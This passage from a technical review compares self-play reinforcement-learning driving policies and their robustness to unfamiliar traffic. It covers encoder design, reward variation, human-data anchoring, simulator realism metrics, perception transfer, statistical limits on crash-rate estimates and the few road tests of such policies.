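BehaviorBench's self-play policy encodes up to 31 surrounding vehicles in one branch of the network, and the road and the ego vehicle in two others. An LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, processes the combined result. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy with a similar layout in the same simulator, PufferDrive, using a network that encodes the vehicles as a set, with max pooling. Even with the set encoder, their policy collided more often among unfamiliar drivers. It collided in 1.0% of random Waymo scenes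 in self-play. Among replayed drivers, it collided in 2.7% of scenes and was at fault in 2.1%.

The value of an action shows why. In the notation of Q-learning, it is

$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

The state $s$ contains the positions and speeds of the cars, but the next state $s'$ also depends on what their drivers do. Drivers who behave differently from those in training can produce a different $s'$ from the same $s$, so the correct value can change even though the input is the same. Permutation invariance does not address this change because it concerns only the order in which $s$ lists the cars.

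Suppose that merging into a gap is worth 1 if the car behind makes room and −10 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 0.5. If 999 of 1,000 drivers in training make room, merging is worth 0.989 on average, and the policy should merge. If only 900 of 1,000 new drivers do, merging is worth −0.1, and the policy should wait. A network that receives only the current positions and speeds makes the same choice in both cases, whether they are encoded as a list, a grid or a set.

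A policy could use its LSTM's memory to recognise drivers who have just refused to let another car in, since they may refuse again. But if every car in training follows the same policy, the network gains little by learning to tell drivers apart.

### Varied rewards and the case for Gigaflow

Gigaflow's results on three outside benchmarks are strong evidence that self-play with varied rewards can prepare a policy for unfamiliar drivers. Gigaflow scored 93.8 on ordinary nuPlan scenes, while BehaviorBench's self-play policy scored only 67.2, even though it had trained on nuPlan's maps. The BehaviorBench policy lost points mainly for uncomfortable driving and getting too close to other vehicles.

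Distelzweig and colleagues direct their criticism at self-play with standard, fixed rewards. They accept that Gigaflow's method is highly effective but see two drawbacks. Its training took ten days on eight graphics chips, compared with about 20 hours on the same number of chips for their own policies. Designers also still have to choose the range of reward weights, which replaces one design problem with another. Cornelisse and colleagues similarly object that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms as well as other randomisation. The longer training seems a minor drawback financially, since it cost under $8,000, but the cost of choosing the rewards is harder to estimate.

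It is also uncertain how far Gigaflow's success extends. The traffic in its three benchmarks followed rules, and Gigaflow is closed-source, so other teams can't easily test its policy among SMART's cars or BehaviorBench's aggressive drivers.

Varying the rewards may not be enough without the rest of Gigaflow's method. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested their own reward-conditioned policy as the driver of the ego vehicle in the interactive scenes. With the normal settings, it caused collisions in 3.7% of scenes with IDM traffic, close to the 4.0% for the policy with the simple fixed reward. This shows no large benefit from varied rewards, although the comparison is imperfect because the two policies control the vehicle in different ways. The policies trained on Tartu's map also had varied rewards but still relied too much on other drivers to make room. Gigaflow had far more training than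 either, and some of its simulated drivers sometimes failed to see other cars.

Some drivers can also be trained to cause difficulties. Zhang and colleagues use a teacher policy that controls some of the cars and tries to make a student policy crash. The teacher must then take the student's place and drive through the same scene without crashing, to show that it can be done. Both policies must stay close to recorded human driving, so the teacher can't just ram the student. As the student improves, the teacher has to find harder problems. They tested the method on more than 100 hand-designed highway scenes not used in training, in which scripted drivers cut in or braked hard. They report significantly fewer collisions in these scenes and in ordinary traffic.

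### A rule-based planner with a learned fallback

The hybrid planner starts with PDM, which predicts that every other car will keep its current velocity for four seconds. PDM then simulates 15 possible paths with different target speeds, and the hybrid follows the best one unless every path would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. In that case, the hybrid simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second and chooses the one with the highest benchmark score.

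On the interactive scenes, the hybrid scored higher than the self-play policy in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. The exception was cautious traffic, where the hybrid averaged 39.1 and the self-play policy 40.1. Some of the hybrid's advantage comes from choosing actions with the same formula that the benchmark uses for scoring, but its lower collision rates are a real improvement. In IDM traffic, for example, it caused collisions in 0.8% of scenes, compared with 4.0% for the self-play policy.

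However, the hybrid also depends on how other cars react. Its collision rate was 0.3% in self-play traffic and 11.5% in replay. Simulating the policy's actions for more than a second didn't solve the problem, and its scores on the interactive scenes gradually declined. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the decline to the prediction that other cars will not respond, which makes the planner too cautious when it looks far ahead in dense traffic.

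The hybrid's advantage over PDM was much smaller on established benchmarks. It scored 92.5 to PDM's 92.1 on ordinary nuPlan scenes, and 43.2 to PDM's 41.7 on InterPlan's rare situations. nuPlan ran too slowly to simulate eight actions at each step, so the hybrid used only the policy's most likely action there.

### Human driving as an anchor

Using recorded human driving can also make self-play less likely to produce conventions that work only between copies of the policy. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) first trained a large model to predict how people drive. During self-play, they rewarded their much smaller policy for actions to which this model gave a high probability, and penalised it for differences between its action probabilities and the model's.

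The policy's realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement. In a separate comparison, adding only the reward for likely actions did not help. Even with a small human model that scored only 0.64, the policy reached about 0.73. However, realism scores measure how closely a policy's driving resembles a person's, so they don't show whether it avoids collisions with people who drive differently from its training partners.

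Cornelisse and colleagues measured collisions more directly and asked how much human data a policy needs. They trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers, using between ten minutes and 30 hours of driving. This network, called the anchor, then stayed fixed while a new policy learned by self-play for 20 billion steps. Training minimised

$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

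Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss, τ is the anchor, π is the policy, $o$ is what the vehicle observes, and λ is 0.075. The sum is zero if the policy and the anchor give every action the same probability. Suppose the anchor brakes with probability 80% and drives on with probability 20%. If the policy reverses these probabilities, the sum is 0.83. If it brakes only 1% of the time, the sum is 3.2. The policy can therefore depart from human habits when the reward is large enough, but the loss penalizes it heavily for ruling out an action that people often take.

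The table shows results among replayed drivers in random Waymo scenes not used for training. A policy succeeds if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human data | Collisions caused | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

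With thirty minutes of human driving data, the policy caused two-thirds fewer collisions. But it left the road more often, so its success rate hardly changed. It also drove more slowly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, which may explain part of the reduction in collisions. The collisions it caused were less often severe, with 2% changing its speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without human data.

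Even without human data, this self-play policy did much better among replayed drivers than BehaviorBench's. It had a collision of any kind in 2.7% of random scenes, whereas BehaviorBench's policy caused one in 9.5%. Both teams used PufferDrive, Waymo scenes and networks with 0.6 to 0.65 million weights. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar drivers therefore depends heavily on other training details, such as the reward and the vehicle controls, though it is unclear which matter most.

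Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed drivers. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes where copies of the policy drove the other cars. Training on recorded traffic can therefore also produce overfitting.

A harder test used the 200 scenes in which the ego vehicle's path crossed the most other paths. The next table gives the share of runs in which each policy caused a collision.

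| Human data | Replayed drivers | IDM drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Human data reduced collisions by about half in traffic made up of replayed drivers. The improvement in IDM traffic was smaller and less consistent. With 30 minutes of data, the success rate there was 89.0%, compared with 89.3% without any. Human data therefore seems to help most when the new drivers resemble the people who supplied it.

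These policies practised on 50,000 scenes, and the number of practice scenes had a larger effect than the human data. Without human data, a policy that practised on ten scenes caused collisions in 46% of the difficult runs with replayed drivers. The rate fell to 7.6% with 1,000 scenes and 4.1% with 10,000, but did not fall further with 50,000. IDM traffic showed the same pattern, with the rate falling from 43% with ten scenes to 3.2% with 10,000. Up to 10,000 scenes, more varied roads and starting positions made the policy safer among both kinds of unfamiliar driver, even though it had trained only with copies of itself.

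## What simulated traffic can show about real roads

None of the driving policies tested so far met human drivers on a public road, and even the human drivers in log replay are recordings. But simulation has advantages that road tests lack. In the lane-change experiment of Huegle and colleagues, 80 trained policies each drove 260 scenarios at thirteen traffic densities, a total of 20,800 drives. A simulator can give every policy the same traffic, so a difference in score comes from the policy rather than from lighter traffic. It can also put a policy that trained with six cars in range into traffic with fourteen, which would be reckless on a road if nobody knew whether the policy would crash.

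Simulators can also produce situations that no test car has recorded. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to generate camera images and laser distance measurements of rare events. Google DeepMind had trained Genie 3 on a large and varied collection of videos.

A failure in simulation is often stronger evidence than a success. IDM cars brake for anyone who cuts in, so a policy that still hits them is unlikely to do better among people who might not brake. A policy that avoids collisions may do so only because the IDM cars brake for it, so its success is weaker evidence of how it would do on real roads.

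### Benchmarks that a simple planner can solve

PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions, scores 92.13 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes but only 41.68 on InterPlan's rare situations. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that Val14 barely measures the ability to negotiate with other drivers.

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it fails on InterPlan by getting stuck behind obstructions rather than by crashing. Its score for progress along the route falls from 90.3 on Val14 to 44.9 on InterPlan, while its collision subscore falls only from 97.9 to 91.3. The self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained scores 25 points lower than PDM-Closed on Val14 but matches it on InterPlan, at 42.10.

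An easy benchmark can also hide differences between encoders. If a planner can score 92 without accounting for how other cars will respond, a network that represents those cars better can raise the score only a little. Canevaro and colleagues found almost no difference on Val14 between Deep Sets and the best of their adapted Transformers, and the easy scenes may be part of the reason.

*Dash2Sim* (2026) provides a harder test by rebuilding work zones from 17 cities in simulation, using dashcam videos. PDM-Closed scores 53.0 there and leaves the drivable area in 27% of scenes. Diffusion Planner, which learned from nuPlan recordings, scores 24.0 and collides in 52% of scenes. It trails PDM-Closed by 29 points in these work zones, compared with only about nine on Val14.

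Benchmark scores also need care when they compare a policy with a human driver. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, scores a replay of the recorded human drive on Val14 at 93.53 when the other cars also repeat their recorded movements, but at 80.32 when IDM cars replace them. PDM-Closed scores 92.12 with IDM cars. This doesn't show that PDM-Closed drives better than the human, because the human chose a path for the traffic that was really there, and the recording can't adapt when an IDM car takes a different position.

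### How closely simulated drivers resemble people

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for models of road users, measures how realistic simulated traffic is. A model receives about one second of a real scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For each vehicle, the scoring program collects features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge. It sorts the simulated values into ranges and uses them to estimate how probable the recorded values are. For example, if the real car drove at 10 to 11 m/s at some moment and 30% of the simulated speeds fall in that range, the recorded speed has a probability of 0.3. The program averages these probabilities over time on a logarithmic scale, then takes a weighted average over all the features to get a realism score between 0 and 1.

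Even an exact copy of the recording scores below 1. Suppose a real car spends half the scene in one speed range and half in another. Each range has a probability of 0.5 in the copy, so the copy scores 0.5 for speed.

Distelzweig and colleagues calculated realism scores for their traffic agents on the 1,000 interactive scenes:

| Traffic | Overall realism | Speed and acceleration | Interaction | Position on the road |
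|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| SMART (imitation) | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Self-play policy | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Random actions | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Random actions already score 0.41, so the raw scores understate the differences. On a scale where random actions are 0% and the recording is 100%, SMART reaches 85%, IDM 67% and the self-play policy 59%. The largest gaps are in speed and acceleration. The self-play policy's reward did not include comfort, so the policy was not rewarded for accelerating as gently as people do.

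Whether IDM outperforms the self-play policy depends on the measure. The self-play cars were closer to the real cars' positions, with an average distance of 6.5 m compared with 7.4 m for the IDM cars.

A high realism score also doesn't show that a model reacts correctly to a new policy. The recording contains only the other drivers' responses to what the human driver did. If a policy cuts in where the human waited, the recording can't show whether the driver behind would have braked. Rahmani and colleagues list this kind of validity among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation did not fully address.

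### Opposite faults of replayed and reactive traffic

Replayed cars move like people but can't respond to the policy being tested, while reactive cars, such as those controlled by IDM, respond but don't move like people. BehaviorBench's self-play policy therefore looked dangerous in replay and much safer among IDM cars. Its collision rate among real drivers could fall between the two measured rates, but it might not.

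Replay also causes problems when a car enters the scene partway through. If the ego vehicle has left its recorded path, the new car may appear right in front of it or inside it. In training, the simulator in *DriveZero* therefore adds a late car only if the ego vehicle is within 5 m of its recorded position, points in nearly the recorded direction, and would not overlap with the car. This prevents impossible crashes, but it also removes some traffic when the policy drives differently from the recorded human driver.

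Collision scores from replay can even rank planners in the wrong order. *iPad* (2025), which presents a camera-based planner, compares 20 saved versions of the planner on recorded scenes and in a closed-loop test in CARLA. Versions with better collision scores on the recorded scenes tended to drive worse in the closed-loop test. The paper suggests that this may be because the recorded cars cannot react. In replay, a planner can improve its collision score by avoiding cars that would have made room for it.

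IDM traffic can also hide an improvement. Xiaomi's team let copies of its policy drive some of the surrounding cars in training, a method called self-play, and found little benefit on nuPlan. The team attributes this to the benchmark's IDM cars, because interacting with them more naturally doesn't improve the score. It still used self-play to train the version for its road vehicles.

Rahmani and colleagues note that rule-based models such as IDM reproduce important features of traffic as a whole but not the variety of individual drivers. Because a crash can depend on one unusual driver, simulated rings may predict how much a policy slows down in heavy traffic more accurately than how often it crashes.

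### Imperfect detection

Most of the policies in these comparisons receive the exact position and speed of every car in range. Real sensors miss cars, report cars that aren't there and can't detect what is behind a truck. Huegle and colleagues' noise test shifted distances and speeds but removed no cars from the input.

An undetected car is a difficult error for any encoder. A set encoder can take either three cars or four, so nothing in its input indicates that a fourth is hidden. A false detection can also badly distort the summary when the encoder uses max pooling, because one nonexistent car can replace the largest value in many components.

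*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) dealt with detection by training a camera network to imitate part of a self-play policy. The policy, trained in the TerraZero simulator, is a Deep Sets network with max pooling. It pools its inputs into two summaries of 64 numbers each, one describing the road and the other describing the other road users. The camera network learned to predict these summaries directly, rather than detecting every car and lane and giving the resulting lists to the policy. Many different sets of cars produce the same summary, so the camera network doesn't have to reconstruct details that pooling would discard. But the method isn't limited to set encoders, since a camera network could also learn to predict the hidden layers of a network with a fixed-list input.

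Each training example pairs camera images with an exact description of the same scene. The camera policy is trained to give each action the same probability as the self-play policy does, and to treat two scenes as similar when the self-play policy does. No stage uses a human driver's path as the correct answer.

The team tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings and draws realistic camera images from new viewpoints. Its driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, comfort and the share of the route completed. Across 88 scenarios, the camera policy scored 0.490 and the self-play policy with exact data scored 0.520.

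*TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor from October, measures how much detection errors worsen driving performance. All four policies in the table use the same decision layers, taken from the self-play policy.

| Source of the scene data | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Exact data, original encoders | 0.647 |
| Exact data, retrained encoders | 0.645 |
| Camera network that predicts the summaries | 0.574 |
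| Camera network that detects cars and lanes | 0.361 |

Retraining the encoders on exact data barely lowered the score, so the training method preserved the policy's ability. Replacing exact data with detected cars and lanes reduced the score by 44%. The drop would be smaller with a better detector, and part of it comes from the change of dataset, since the camera networks were trained on nuPlan images, while the test scenes come from nuScenes, another set of recordings. But a policy that does well with exact data can lose much of its ability when it depends on a detector.

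Xiong and colleagues also report a higher score of 0.636 for the camera policy, but for that version they added 300,000 images from reconstructions of the test scenes, covering 10% of the total route length. The score of 0.574 is therefore better evidence of how the policy would do in a place it had not seen.

### What cameras and simple renderings leave out

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) get from self-play to camera-based driving in a different way. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws traffic from the driver's viewpoint as plain boxes, with strips for lane markings and small spheres for traffic lights. A permutation-invariant policy first learns by self-play from exact data. A larger network then drives all the cars using the drawn images, and the first policy supplies the path it should have taken from each situation. Finally, the team adapts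 the network's vision layers to real photographs while leaving its planning layers unchanged.

On HUGSIM, the resulting policy scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. The advantage was larger for a simpler version of the network that outputs only one path, which scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 when trained by imitation. The simpler version scored 30.1 when it controlled just one car during training instead of all of them, so most of its advantage over imitation came from practising in a closed loop and a smaller part from self-play.

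In both projects, the first policy knows about objects that the camera can't see. Suppose it brakes for a cyclist behind a parked van. The camera policy receives an image showing only the van, so it learns to brake for parked vans, although most of them don't hide a cyclist. Xiong and colleagues have not separated the effect of hidden objects from that of other perception errors, so the size of this problem is unknown.

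Simplified scenes also lack information that human drivers use. The boxes in TerraTransfer have no brake lights or hand signals, and the first version had little exposure to pedestrians and cyclists and only partial support for traffic lights. Gigapixel does not show debris, unusual obstacles, weather or changes in lighting.

HUGSIM has its own flaws, especially in its hardest tier, where other cars try to hit the ego vehicle and sometimes pass through one another. Xiong and colleagues found that a policy that just accelerates straight ahead scores 0.227 in this tier, while their camera policy, which waits for oncoming cars, scores 0.162. Rowe and colleagues similarly found that the imitation-trained network outscored their self-play version here, 32.5 to 21.6, apparently because it drove fast enough to escape. Over the whole benchmark, the imitation-trained network's collisions happened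 at an average of 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the self-play version. A low score in the hardest tier may therefore reflect caution that would be sensible on a road.

### How much driving would rule out rare crashes

In the highway test of Contreras and colleagues, the ego-attention policy completed 500 episodes and none ended early. This doesn't mean that its crash rate is zero. If the probability of a crash in each independent run is $p$, the probability of 500 runs without a crash is $(1-p)^{500}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this result would occur only 5% of the time:

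$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.006$$

Five hundred runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.6% per run. For any large number of runs $n$ without a crash, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$. If each run lasted 40 seconds, the 500 runs would total 5.6 hours, and the policy could still crash as often as once every 1.9 hours.

Human drivers crash far less often. Xiong and colleagues cite US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash rates equivalent to one collision in about 16,000 hours of driving. At an average of 50 km/h, that is about 800,000 km. The real rate is probably somewhat higher, because people don't report every minor collision.

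Showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes no more often than this would take about 48,000 hours of driving without a crash, or 2.4 million km at the same average speed. A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would need 60 days. A policy exactly as safe as the average human would have three crashes on average in that time, and only a 5% chance of passing the test by having none. To have an 80% chance of passing, a policy would have to be about 13 times safer than the average human. A longer test could allow some crashes, which would give a policy only slightly safer than people a better chance of passing. Serious crashes are rarer than minor ones, so measuring their rate would take longer.

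At PufferDrive's speed, a simulator could produce 48,000 hours of driving in about an hour and a half, but the result would apply only to the simulated traffic. Gigaflow's policy drove 3 million km between incidents, nearly four times the human figure of 800,000 km, but all the other drivers were copies of that policy.

Outside benchmarks are much smaller. The 44,097 Waymax scenes in Gigaflow's test last about nine seconds each, or roughly 110 hours in total. That is enough to show that one policy collides ten times as often as another, as in the comparison with the Tartu Deep Sets policy, but not that either is as safe as a human driver.

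### Do simulator scores predict driving on roads?

Many studies check a benchmark by comparing it with another simulator. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a test that needs a sixth as many planning steps as nuPlan and reports a strong correlation with nuPlan's closed-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the published scores of eight methods on NAVSIM, which scores planned paths in recorded scenes, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but it falls to 0.45 for NAVSIM's collision score alone. These figures are rough because they come from only eight methods, and they can't show that either benchmark predicts driving on a road, because two simulators can share the same faults.

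*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares a planner's decisions on real camera images with its decisions on simulated versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 cm, and the choice between going and stopping agreed in 99.0% of cases. This is good evidence that the simulated images were accurate enough for that planner. The other road users followed their recorded paths, so the check doesn't cover how people would react to the planner.

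*Sim2Val* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. The study selected events from road tests of a learned driving policy, such as intersections, bends and stops. For each event, it replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive in simulation for eight seconds. Measures such as the distance from the lane center and the distance to the nearest road user at the end correlated highly between the simulated and real drives. Simulation can therefore predict some aspects of ordinary driving over a few seconds, but these results don't show that it predicts crashes.

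Such a correlation can reduce the amount of road testing. If a simulator gives high results in the same events as the road test, a large number of simulated runs can help correct for chance in a small road sample. With a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate can fall at best to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value. In one of the study's nuPlan experiments, which combined four measures of driving on intersection scenes, $\rho^2$ was 0.568. The variance could then fall to 43%, as if the sample were 2.3 times as large. The same reduction for crashes would still leave about 21,000 of the 48,000 hours, and researchers would need real crashes to measure the correlation.

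No published study appears to have tested whether a policy's drop in performance in denser simulated traffic predicts its drop in denser real traffic. None appears to have compared a set encoder with a list or grid encoder on public roads either. Researchers could start with the method in *Sim2Val*. They could group recorded road events by the number of cars in range, rerun them in simulation, and check whether the simulated and real results agree less as the number of cars rises.

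### Road tests of policies trained by reinforcement learning

Road tests of these policies are rare. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, found that the overwhelming majority of studies were done only in simulation. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a method for running a CARLA-trained policy on a full-size vehicle without further training, and reports that such tests remain very limited.

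A policy can transfer to a real vehicle without encountering much traffic. In *MILER* (2026), a policy trained with PPO in simulation drove two real vehicles around a 3 km test track with tight bends, tall grass and obstacles such as trees, containers and poles. Each vehicle completed three laps in a row without human intervention, even though training used only the first vehicle's wheelbase. The result is evidence that the policy can transfer to real steering and sensors, but avoiding stationary obstacles doesn't require predicting what other vehicles will do.

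*World Engine* (2026) reports a longer test on public roads. Its policy learned first by imitating more than 80,000 hours of human driving, then by reinforcement learning in simulated variations of dangerous scenes. The second stage reduced collisions by up to 45.5% in a simulator with more than 10,000 scenarios. On the road, the policy drove 200 km without a disengagement, in which the safety driver has to take over. By the same calculation as for crashes, the true rate could still be as high as one disengagement every 67 km. Collisions are rarer than disengagements, so the road test is far too short to confirm a 45.5% reduction in them.

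Some companies already use simulation to train policies for their products. comma.ai uses the policy from *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) in a driver-assistance system. The policy is trained in a learned simulator, but it controls only the steering and learns from human driving instead of rewards. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, the robotaxi company Pony.ai says that its training system, which uses a reward function and simulated worlds, is in production.

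Xiaomi's road test is the most relevant to dense traffic. The policy in *DriveZero* uses a form of ego-attention and takes up to 96 other road users as input. For road use, the team trained it by self-play in scenes from the company's own recordings. The input sometimes included the errors of the car's real detection system, to teach the policy to cope with them. Xiaomi then put the policy on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. The *DriveZero* report includes a video but gives no distance, number of interventions or collision rate. The demonstration shows that a policy with a set encoder can control a car in dense real traffic, but not how reliably it does so or whether a different encoder would have done worse.
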